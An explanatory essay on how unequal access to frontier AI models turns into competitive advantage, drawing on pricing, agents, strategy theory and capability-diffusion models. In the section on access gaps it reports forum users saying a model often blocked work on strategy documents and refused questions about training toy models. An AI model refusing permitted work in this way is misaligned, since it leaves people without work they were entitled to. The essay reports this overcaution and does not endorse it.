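# Access to AI as a competitive advantage, and how fast frontier capabilities spread

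## What access to frontier AI means, and how access can differ

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date, released or not. In late 2026 a few companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most other firms and people rent what those companies choose to offer, or use cheaper models that reach the same ability later. An access gap is the difference between the AI that two parties can use at the same time, such as a large bank and a small one, or a developer's own staff and its customers. Some researchers expect good AI to reach nearly everyone within months, which would make early access worth little, while others expect the parties who have it first to use their head start to get further ahead.

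### Training, running and selling a model

A language model consists of parameters (billions or trillions of numbers) and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training is how the developer finds good values for the parameters. The developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusts the parameters slightly after each error, and later trains the model further on tasks whose results people or programs can grade. Training requires computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it labels the figure speculative.

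Inference means running the finished model to get output. A single use costs very little next to training, but the cost comes back with every use. Business customers and programmers usually pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. On the price list that OpenAI had in force for large business customers at the end of October 2026, the charge for a request was

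cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate),

plus a small fee for input that the service had kept from an earlier request. GPT-6 Astra, then the strongest general model on the list, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The smallest, GPT-6 Luna, cost $0.10 and $0.50. A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 therefore came to $30 with Astra and 30 cents with Luna.

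But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits that technique with significant gains in capability over the preceding year. Users pay for the tokens in those steps, so a customer with a larger budget can often get better work out of the same model. A model with a higher token price can still be cheaper to use. In several of its own evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra cost less per task than earlier models with lower token prices, because it needed far fewer tokens.

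A closed model can be used only through its developer's or a partner's service, and its parameters, also called weights, stay on the company's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary office computer to run. Most people who use such a model still pay a company to run it, but they can choose which one. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with it, which is one reason to call the model "open weight" and not "open source".

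Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability without anyone repeating the stronger model's training. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had published, trained it further on answers from its own stronger model, R1, and released the result.

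An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its user's behalf. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. An agent can also start and direct other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, reports test runs in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

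### Having an agent, having a good one, having many

Once AI works this way, access involves more than whether someone can use it. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides access into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether a party can use even one agent. Someone must offer the agent where the party lives, the law must allow it, and the necessary infrastructure must exist. The party must also be able to afford the agent and to manage its language and interface. Sharp and colleagues add that an agent needs more than a model. It also needs software that connects the model to tools and keeps it on task, and this software is still complex and comes from few suppliers. For the same reason, they do not call open-weight release fairer than a closed service. Open-weight release gives users the model, but computing power and engineering skill then become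 the scarce resources, and richer parties have more of both. Customers of a closed service don't have to supply these themselves, but they depend on the provider's updates and rules.

An agent's quality covers its underlying model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed and reliability, the tools and databases it can reach, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly at a help desk). On this account, reasoning ability and tools probably matter most for inequality, and access to one can spread without access to the other. Cheap inference could give everyone strong reasoning while a few platforms still decide whose agents may connect to their systems. Anthropic already sells speed separately, charging double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as fast.

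Quantity is the number of agents that a party can run. More agents can try more routes to a solution at the same time, and Sharp and colleagues cite experiments in which adding agents improved results, especially on hard tasks. They also note that very similar agents produce overlapping work, which makes the returns fall off sharply. Several modest agents of different kinds can still outperform one advanced agent, so a party without the best model may be able to make up part of the difference by running more agents, though a poor party can afford fewer of them.

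The paper gives two reasons why unequal access to frontier AI differs from unequal access to computers or the internet. The first is that one person can delegate work to many agents at once. A better tool makes an hour of work more productive, but the user still has to put in the hour. Someone with a hundred agents is more like an employer with a hundred staff, limited by the budget and the ability to check their work. The second reason is that agents may compete directly, bargaining, bidding and planning against each other for their owners. If a landlord's agent and a tenant's agent negotiate a rent, the tenant's agent may be excellent by last year's standard and still lose, because the outcome depends on relative ability. If much of the economy came to work this way, giving everyone good AI would not by itself remove the disadvantage of having the second-best.

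The argument is conceptual, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that automated negotiation and delegation on this scale are largely unmeasured. Neither feature is entirely new. Large firms have always been able to hire more people than small ones, and programs have traded against each other on stock exchanges for decades. But agents would change the price of extra labor and the range of work it can do. Sharp and colleagues also point out that a fall in that price could help the weaker side more, because a start-up could run operations that once needed a large payroll, and a consumer's agent could compare offers and flag deceptive pricing.

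### Where an access gap comes from

Two parties that both want to use the best AI can end up with different AI for several reasons. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post by Nardo (2026), lists five, in descending order of how serious Nardo expects each to become. The post compares employees of AI developers with independent safety researchers. Its list also applies to comparisons between businesses, although the ranking applies less well.

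Access differs first by whether a model is released at all. A developer may keep a model for its own use or make a restricted release, offering it only to chosen customers or institutions. In September 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale but reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, so a web-design firm, for example, could not buy Mythos 5.1 at any price, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In July Nardo had thought it plausible, with a chance of perhaps one in ten, that the models then arriving would be the last that almost anyone could buy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since put stronger models on general sale.

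Delayed release is a milder restriction on access. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a limited set of organisations got it first and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nardo judged that, up to mid-2026, waits of a few weeks had done outsiders little harm because successive models differed so little.

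Because of safeguards, two customers who pay for the same product can get different capabilities. Fable 5.2 checks requests for dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity, and sends many of those it flags to a less capable model. A biology lecturer with a harmless question may therefore pay for Fable and get an answer from the older Opus 5. Anthropic lets life-science and security professionals apply for looser settings. Nardo expected safeguards to matter little, but the replies to Nardo's post are better evidence on this point. One researcher reported that the original Fable 5 fairly often blocked work on strategy documents, and another that it refused questions about training even toy models. Others had no trouble, so we know that the problem exists but not how common it is.

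Access also differs in cost and rate limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* lists subscriptions from $19 to $199 a month. The cheapest plan allows two subagents to run at once, and the two most expensive allow eight. Nardo ranks cost only fourth because philanthropists could pay safety researchers' bills. A small manufacturer can't count on that help, so cost surely ranks higher for businesses.

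Finally, access can include ways to adapt a model, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on one's own examples. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6.2 Astra, its top model since November, according to the software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). An insurer with twenty years of claims files can include some of them in a request but cannot train the model on them. Nardo doubts that this puts outsiders at much of a disadvantage, since developers tune their models thoroughly for their own work, and the models' skill at that work should carry over to other tasks. This reasoning is sound for programmers but weaker for the insurer, because claims files are unlike anything in an AI company's daily work.

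### Months, points and money

People describe the distance between better and worse AI in two ways that are easy to confuse. A lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its arrival in a cheaper, open or public one. A capability gap is the difference in ability between two models on the same date, measured in points on some scale.

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points. GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released three days later, scored 158.2. The capability gap between them was 6.6 points, but that figure can't be converted directly into months. The time lag is counted from the date when closed models passed 151.6, which was 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was thus about five months behind at its release.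 Epoch's average for open-weight models in early 2026 was four months, or six on a stricter test. The length of GPT-5.5's own lead would be known only when an open model reached 158.2.

A lag can become a greater disadvantage even if its length stays the same. Nardo measures the disadvantage as U(T) ÷ U(T − δ), where U(T) is the factor by which the best model at time T speeds up its user's work and δ is the lag. If U grows at a constant percentage rate, the ratio stays the same. If the growth rate rises, so does the ratio. Nardo illustrates this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. It projects that in June 2028 the best internal model will speed up software research 2.8 times, and a model three months older about 2 times. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9. The ratio for a three-month lag would therefore rise from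 1.4 to about 9. This forecast is of very fast progress, and Nardo thinks the figures overstate the loss to outsiders, because AI speeds up their work less than it speeds up programming.

A lead expressed in months or points does not measure what a business or a person gains from it. Measuring that gain requires answering three questions. How large is the advantage, in work done, money earned or contests won, when one party has a better model or can run more copies of it? How long does it last, counting both the lag and the time rivals need to put the newly available model to use? Does it compound or erode in the meantime? An advantage compounds when it helps produce further advantage and so keeps growing after its first cause has gone. For example, a firm might use an early model to win customers, then spend the revenue on the next model before its rivals can. An advantage erodes as rivals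 get the same tool or copy what the firm made with it.

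## Economic theory on when better access becomes a lasting advantage

In business strategy, the standard theory of which advantages last makes early access to AI look like a weak candidate. This theory, the resource-based view of the firm, explains differences in profit by what each firm owns and knows how to do. Barney (1991), in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, argued that a resource can support a lasting advantage if it is valuable, few competitors have it, they can't easily imitate it, and they can't find a substitute. A drug patent meets all four conditions until it expires or a competitor finds a different molecule that works as well. The company that holds the patent needs electricity just as much, but its competitors can buy the same electricity, so it gives none of them an advantage.

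### The sceptical case

In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025), Wingate, Burns and Barney apply a three-part version of these tests to AI. They accept that AI is valuable but deny that any company can keep it to itself or stop others from copying it, and they respond to the reasons a company might give for thinking otherwise. Money and hardware let a few companies train the largest models, but each generation needs a huge investment to gain a few percentage points on the standard tests, and small models keep improving. Researchers publish their algorithms. Engineers change employers readily, and universities are training more of them. Private data is perhaps the best defence, in their view, but developers are learning to use synthetic data and to adapt models from few examples, so rivals will need less and less private data.

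Wingate, Burns and Barney's main example is start-ups that sell AI therapists. The start-ups all build on the same few platforms, so their products perform about equally well. One may lead at first because it has a better prompt or better therapy transcripts for fine-tuning, but the three researchers expect that lead to disappear quickly. The company that stays ahead will be the one with a partnership that brings in patients, or with customers who refer their friends. Barney says more bluntly in the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* that if everyone asks a chatbot for seven toothbrush innovations, everyone gets about the same seven.

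The argument is strong for AI that anyone can buy. It is weaker for a model that its developer sells only to chosen customers, because such a model is rare while the restriction lasts. Wingate, Burns and Barney also argue that lasting value comes from human creativity, because AI is poor at going beyond its training data. That judgement was about the models of the time and has held up poorly, but the argument about imitation doesn't depend on it. They also concede that AI will give some firms "transitory" advantages. This concession is the important part for early access, because a temporary advantage can have permanent effects.

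Barney himself qualified the argument in an article with Martin Reeves, who chairs the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They think generative AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to confer one, but that it may amplify an advantage rivals can't replicate with AI. Suppose two drug companies rent the same model, and one of them has thirty years of unpublished trial results. Only that company can use the model to find patterns in those results, so its lead can grow even though both companies have equal access. Closing an access gap therefore won't always help the follower.

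### What a firm can build with a rented model

An input that anyone can buy can't give one firm a lasting advantage. Dierickx and Cool (1989) accept this in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*. They also recall Barney's earlier, stronger argument that firms competing to buy an input bid its price up to roughly what it will earn them, so a buyer profits only by luck or by judging its value better than the others did. If ten banks bid for three months' early use of a model, the winner should expect to pay about what the three months are worth, and the developer keeps the gain. But a developer may have other reasons for choosing its early customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI put Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley ahead of their competitors by giving them early access to GPT-4.

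But Dierickx and Cool also observe that firms can't buy some of the assets they need, such as a reputation for quality, the loyalty of dealers, or a research team's shared know-how, and have to build them up over years. They compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub. Spending on research is the water coming in through the tap, know-how is the level in the tub, and obsolescence is the leak. A firm can increase its research spending at any moment, but its know-how takes time to grow.

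Renting a model can help a firm build up assets such as knowledge or a reputation faster. Rivals who rent it later will get the same help, but by then the early user may have accumulated more. They can't always catch up by spending more, because crash programmes tend to be inefficient, and a firm that doubles its research budget for half the time usually learns less. Dierickx and Cool give the example of an English lord's lawn, which took good soil, seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing. AI agents may make it easier to catch up, since they can do in days some of the work that used to take months. But a reputation for reliability will still take time to build, because a customer needs a year to find out whether a supplier is reliable for a year.

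### How a head start could feed itself

A firm with more know-how may accumulate it faster, because existing know-how often makes the next discovery easier. Dierickx and Cool call this pattern "success breeds success." It could happen with AI in several ways, each of which can fail.

**Reinvested profits** can make an early advantage last. A software company with early access to a better coding model can make its product for less and spend the savings on more agents or on early use of the next model. But once two or three competitors have the same model, they can cut prices, and the savings go to customers instead. Korinek and Vipra reported in late 2024 that the leading AI developers' own prices barely covered the cost of running their models, despite fast-growing demand, because the models were such close substitutes. Retained profit also matters less when rivals can raise money from investors.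 xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. So reinvestment should help most where outside money is hard to get and the early user has few direct competitors. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop open only to developers, in which better AI speeds up work on the next model.

**Data from users.** A better product attracts users, their use produces data, and the data improves the product. Sharp and colleagues think that this loop, run through companies' AI agents, could speed up the rise of superstar firms, the few that dominate an industry. Korinek and Vipra also take the loop seriously, but note that user data is not the main source of improvement in the large models themselves. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to more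 data fall fast enough. Suppose a claims-handling system makes errors in 10% of cases, and its first 10,000 corrected cases bring this down to 6%, the next 10,000 to 5.5%, and the next 10,000 to 5.4%. A leader with 30,000 cases then has an error rate only 0.6 points lower than a rival with 10,000, and each new case improves the rival's system far more than the leader's.

The advantage a firm gets from data also depends on whom the data helps. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning within one user's history. A translation service that learns from everybody's corrections gets better for a customer who joins tomorrow. An assistant that has learnt one lawyer's habits gives that lawyer a reason to stay but is no better for anyone else, so it helps the firm keep customers but does little to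 win new ones. In a shorter policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone system, and lock customers in less. Rivals may also be able to buy the data they lack. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that whether market power lasts depends heavily on whether firms can trade data with one another.

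**Learning to use the tool.** Firms that start early learn which jobs to delegate, how to check the results and where the model fails. Only some of this knowledge applies to other models. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer does when the knowledge is specific to its model. In the first of two periods, the developer sells its model to a firm that adapts it for its own customers. In the second, a competitor offers another model. By then the firm can adapt the first model more cheaply, but in the basic version none of its learning helps with the second. If the learning is weak, the developer charges a high fee while it can and lets the firm leave. If it is stronger, the developer tries to keep the firm by withholding tools and documentation that would also make the competitor's model easier to adopt. If it is very strong, the developer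 lowers its early fee so that the firm uses the model heavily, then earns the money back once leaving has become expensive for the firm.

The same experience can therefore give an early user an edge over later users and leave it in a weak bargaining position with its supplier. When Xu and colleagues assume the firm can apply its experience to a competitor's model, the developer has more trouble keeping the firm as a customer. So general skill in delegating and checking work is worth more to the firm than tricks for one model, which the next version may make useless.

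Competitors also watch and copy. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, separates firms that adopt existing applications from firms that invent new ones. It describes how inventors keep turning back into adopters through imitation and through commoditisation, in which a supplier starts to sell what the firm had built for itself. A firm stays ahead only while it keeps inventing. Imitation probably hits small firms hardest, because the applications they can afford to develop are also the cheapest to copy. Copying is harder when the early user can't say exactly why its own methods work, a condition that Dierickx and Cool call causal ambiguity.

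**Customers and patents.** Early access can also help a firm reach customers before its rivals do. Past sales bring in new ones through word of mouth, and people tend to stay with a service they have chosen. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, but OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, which its technical lead had helped create. That customer lead did not last everywhere. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) reports that in early 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, but Anthropic led in business use of models through programming interfaces, with 32% against OpenAI's 25%. Such interfaces make it fairly easy for a business to switch to another model, which may be why the early lead lasted better among consumers.

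A patent can turn a short lead into a very long one, because it generally lasts twenty years from filing. If a chemical company finds a valuable compound during four months of exclusive access to an AI model and patents it, rivals who get the same model in the fifth month can't use the compound. I know of no other way a few weeks of earlier access could matter so much.

 

Rivals can still look for a way around it, and a capable model makes that search easier for them too. They can also get around a customer base. Xerox had an extensive service network for its copiers, and according to Dierickx and Cool, Canon got around it by designing copiers that needed much less service.

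**Contests where only rank counts.** In most work, a good tool remains useful even when someone else has a better one, but in a bidding war, a trade or a lawsuit, one side's gain is largely the other's loss. The same is true of the negotiations between agents that Sharp and colleagues expect.

How much a small lead is worth then depends on how much chance there is in the contest. The rating system that Korinek and Vipra use to compare models gives a feel for this. It turns a difference of Δ points between two models into the probability that users prefer the higher-rated one's answer:

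probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ ÷ 400)).

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, so users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. They would prefer it 71% of the time to that of the original GPT-4, which was then almost 20 months old and 154 points behind. If a contract went to whichever answer the client preferred, the 37-point lead would be worth little in a single bid but a good deal over a thousand bids. In an auction where the bidder with the better valuation nearly always wins, the same lead could be worth almost the whole prize. It would usually be worth less in a lawsuit, because the facts and the law limit what better argument can do.

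This kind of advantage disappears when the other side gets an equal model, and both sides may then keep paying for expensive AI just to stay level. It can also shrink before then. In a simulated game that rewards players for choosing what few others choose, *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found that a frontier model was worth using only while few competitors used it. Traders who suspect that the other party is better informed can also offer worse prices or stop trading. Even after the advantage is gone, a trading firm keeps its profit, and an insurer that won a test case may benefit from the precedent for years. Whether the advantage compounds depends on how the winner uses these gains, so the other routes to a lasting advantage matter here too.

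### A model of the bathtub

A small calculation shows how these forces combine. Let S be a firm's stock of advantage over its rivals, in customers, know-how or anything else it can accumulate. Each month of exclusive access adds 1 unit. The existing stock also changes every month at a net rate g, which is the rate of compounding minus the rate of erosion:

S(this month) = (1 + g) × S(last month) + 1 during exclusive access,

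S(this month) = (1 + g) × S(last month) afterwards.

If each month the stock generates 5% more of itself and rivals copy 15% of it, g is minus 10%. Over four exclusive months at that rate, the stock grows from 1 to 1.9, 2.7 and 3.4. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Exclusive access | Net monthly rate | Stock when access ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −10% | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
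| 12 months | −10% | 7.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 months | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | +5% | 4.3 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| 1 month | +5% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

In the long run, whether an advantage compounds or erodes matters more than the length of the lead. At a net rate of minus 10%, tripling the lead from four months to twelve doubles the advantage that remains a year after exclusive access ends. Keeping the lead at four months and changing the rate to plus 5% multiplies that advantage by eight. At these rates, the advantage from one exclusive month with compounding overtakes the advantage from an exclusive year with erosion about 13 months after access ends.

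Some firms might have a rolling lead, getting every new model before their rivals do. At minus 10%, their stock levels off at 10 units, where the unit they add each month replaces the tenth they lose. This is a large advantage, and the four-month lead at plus 5% doesn't grow to match it until almost a year and a half after that lead's early access ends. But the rolling lead depends entirely on continued access. If the developer stops favouring a firm, the firm loses half its stock in less than seven months.

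The calculation holds g constant, but in practice it probably changes when rivals get the model. Suppose the stock compounds at 5% a month during the four exclusive months only because nobody else has the tool, and then erodes at 10% a month. The 4.3 units fall to 1.2 within a year, hardly better than if they had eroded from the start. Whether the advantage lasts therefore depends on the rate after exclusivity ends. Compounding is also limited, because 5% a month amounts to 80% a year and the firm eventually runs out of customers to win.

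### When the developer keeps the better model

The discussion so far has treated the supplier as a company that only sells access, to some customers earlier than to others. But AI developers also sell finished products, such as coding assistants, that compete with products built on their models. A company that controls an input may use it to weaken the buyers it competes with, which economists call vertical foreclosure. Besanson models this for AI, with one provider that sells access to its model and also runs its own application.

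The provider can give rivals slower or less reliable service than it gives itself. This wins customers for its own application, but it also drives away rivals who would have paid for access. Besanson derives the difference in service quality that suits the provider best:

gap = (1 ÷ γ) × {α × m × u × [(1 − u) + s] − p × ρ × η ÷ q}.

The part before the minus sign is the gain from customers who switch. It grows with α, the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, and with m, the provider's profit margin on its own application. The market share of the provider's application is u, and that of each rival is s. The part after the minus sign is the lost revenue from access. It depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, how sensitive entry is to service quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive. γ is a cost factor. A provider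 that earns a lot from selling access therefore has less reason to degrade it.

Besanson also estimates the gap for real companies and calls the results illustrative, but they don't follow from the formula they are meant to illustrate. With the paper's own values for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4, γ = 1 and twenty rivals), the gap can't exceed about 0.08 whatever the market shares, yet Besanson reports 0.27. This makes the estimated size of the incentive less credible than its direction.

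Competition limits this kind of discrimination. If one provider's service is slow, another can offer a faster one, and software that routes requests between providers makes switching easier. The risk is greater once customers have built their products around one model. Besanson shows that a provider may then treat everyone equally at first and later lower the quality until rivals are indifferent between staying and leaving, given the cost of switching.

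A provider can instead withhold a model altogether from some customers. Besanson describes this tier-based access with two numbers. The tier gap τ is the difference in capability between the withheld model and the best generally available one, as a fraction of the withheld model's capability. Exclusivity κ is the fraction of paying customers who can't get the withheld model. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which about twelve partners could use in April 2026, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 in cybersecurity and κ at 0.95. In Besanson's economic model, the provider gains more from foreclosure as either number rises, provided the other is above zero. The partners' products improve along with the provider's own, and the excluded firms lose customers.

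In Besanson's account, ordinary competition doesn't erode these profits because it takes place among sellers of the generally available models. They can cut prices and speed up their service, but that doesn't give an excluded firm the missing capability. The profits last until the provider decides to release the model. A provider that always holds back its newest model therefore gives itself and its partners a lead that renews with each new model.

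This conclusion assumes a single provider. If a second developer sells an equally good model to everyone, the excluded firms can buy that one, and the first developer's decision no longer matters. Besanson acknowledges that the market has three major providers and leaves competition between them to later work. The proof shows only that the gain grows with τ and κ; Besanson asserts but does not prove that the profits persist. The proof also leaves out what the provider could earn by selling the withheld model to everyone, although lost sales are what restrain the provider in the case of slow service. Leaving out competitors can matter a great deal, since 16 developers had passed GPT-4 within 20 months of its release. So the theory supports a narrower claim, that profits from a withheld model last until its developer releases it or another developer offers an equally good one.

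Restricting access to a model can also benefit society, even while it raises the developer's profits, if unrestricted release would cause serious harm. For example, the model might help criminals break into computer systems. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the developer publishes its reasons, gives access to every party with a comparable need, including competitors, and states the conditions for wider release. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, when its partners for Mythos Preview included Google and Microsoft.

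## Models of how AI capabilities spread from large developers to everyone else

The bathtub calculation took the length of a lead as given. Two groups of researchers have tried to use the falling cost of training to work out whether such leads last. They share most of their premises, including that more computing power makes a better model and that the cost of reaching any given level of performance keeps falling. One group stresses that the largest developers stay ahead, while the other stresses that their lead will come to matter little, and much of this disagreement is about what to measure.

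### Why the biggest spender stays ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

p = fₜ(i).

The function combines two conversions, from money to arithmetic operations through hardware, and from operations to performance through algorithms. Hardware and algorithms both improve with time, so the same sum buys a better model next year: fₜ₊₁(i) > fₜ(i). Performance is directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test. Capability is what the model can do for a user, and it may appear abruptly while performance improves gradually.

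On a graph with spending along the bottom and performance up the side, f is a rising curve. Next year's curve lies above this year's, so a developer with a fixed budget gets a better model (the performance effect). It also lies to the left, so any given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it (the access effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already derived both effects for training data instead of money in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

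At any given date, more spending produces a more capable model, so whoever spends most has the best one. The access effect therefore doesn't mean that small developers catch up, because an improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model usually raises this year's best as well.

Some invented budgets show what this means in years. Suppose three developers always spend $100 million, $1 million and $1,000 on training, and a dollar buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The wait between one developer reaching a capability and a poorer one reaching it is

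wait = ln(ratio of their budgets) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain).

The developer with a $1 million budget reaches the capability 3.4 years after the largest developer, and the one with $1,000 reaches it 8.5 years after. Every developer gets the capability eventually, but the delays do not shorten as long as the budgets stay the same.

Performance ceilings are the main exception. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and even a budget a thousand times larger can't improve much on that. Often the ceiling is practical, as with a voice-control system that recognises a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from recognising rare words better. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect barely improves its results, while the access effect keeps bringing others closer.

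A ceiling doesn't always remove the leader's advantage. By the time others reach it, the leader may have locked in its customers, and it can still afford to run more copies. Tucker and colleagues add that a small gain near a ceiling can be worth more to a large firm than a big gain is to a small one. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy removes nine errors in ten, and a company with a hundred million users gets that benefit for every user. Tucker and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a capability has little value until it passes a threshold. A self-driving car has almost no market until it is safe enough, so an efficiency gain that gets only one developer to that level of safety gives it the whole market for a time.

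The model assumes that budgets stay constant and that all developers share the same curve, and both simplifications understate the leader's advantage. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. The leaders are also on a different curve because they design some of their own chips and have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this information about GPT-4.

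A third simplification has the opposite effect and probably matters more for ordinary firms. The model counts only the capabilities that each party can train for itself, but most people rent or download an AI model. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone can use a model they could never have afforded to train. Real lags can therefore be months when calculations based on training budgets give years.

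### When the lead in prediction peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give the curve a definite shape, and the shape changes the emphasis. Their measure of performance is loss, which records how badly a model predicts the next token in text, so lower is better. Loss falls with training compute C according to a scaling law, a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

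L = A·C^(−α) + L₀.

L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. With their values (A = 1070, α = 0.155, L₀ = 1.7), ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss above L₀. Removing 30% of what remains takes another tenfold increase, which adds ten times as much compute as the first.

They then compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leader who started from the same budget but keeps raising it. Better algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by 2.8 a year, and better hardware by 1.4. The leader's spending also grows by a factor of 3.57. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92 times a year for the meek developer and 14 times for the leader. If both start with compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

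ΔL = A·C₀^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)].

The difference is zero at the start. Far in the future both terms in the bracket approach zero, so the difference has to rise and then fall. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) ÷ ln(g_h × g_a)] ÷ (α × ln g_i),

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. The numerator is ln(2.64 ÷ 1.37), or 0.658, and the denominator is 0.155 × 1.27, or 0.197. The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, puts the peak at 9.1 years, which the paper gives as about 10.

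The table extends the calculation using the same values. The last column shows how many years earlier the leader reached the meek developer's current loss.

| Years from start | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference | Ratio | Meek developer's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
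| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 | 9.6 |

Measured by the difference in loss, the leader's spending buys a smaller and smaller advantage. Lynch draws that conclusion in an article from MIT's Sloan business school: "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." But the ratio of the two losses grows without limit, and the meek developer falls almost six months further behind every year. The two groups can therefore both be right about the same two developers, because the gap in loss closes while the leader's advantage in time and relative error grows.

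The dates give a reason to doubt that the gap in loss measures what customers care about. The timeline starts when the meek budget was enough to train the best model, which for $1,000 was 2017. With the newer exponent, the leader's advantage over a developer with that budget peaked in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Nearly all the commercial value of frontier models has appeared since that peak, when their advantage should have been shrinking. With the older exponent, the peak falls in 2026.

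Gundlach and colleagues also fit scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to an S-shaped function of loss. The leader's advantage in score rises and then falls, as its advantage in loss does, but it lasts longer if a task requires two or five correct answers in a row. They also calculate that an ideal judge would need about 2.65 ÷ ΔL tokens of text to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error, where ΔL is the difference in loss. That is 13 tokens at the peak and, for the differences in the table, 30 tokens after ten years and 220 after twenty. They read this growth as convergence, but even after twenty years the judge would need only about one long paragraph.

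### Customers who never train a model

Gundlach and colleagues reach a stronger result for businesses that only run models, as most do. Using the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall (discussed below), they infer that a user who can pay one cent per million tokens can run an effectively nine times larger model each year. Developers normally increase training data in step with model size, so a model nine times larger takes 81 times the training compute. Progress in training algorithms contributes another factor of 2.8.

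The compute behind the model this user can afford therefore grows by a factor of about 227 a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. A user who starts with a model built with a ten-thousandth of the frontier's compute would catch up in 3.3 years. After that, the user gains nothing from further price cuts until a better model exists.

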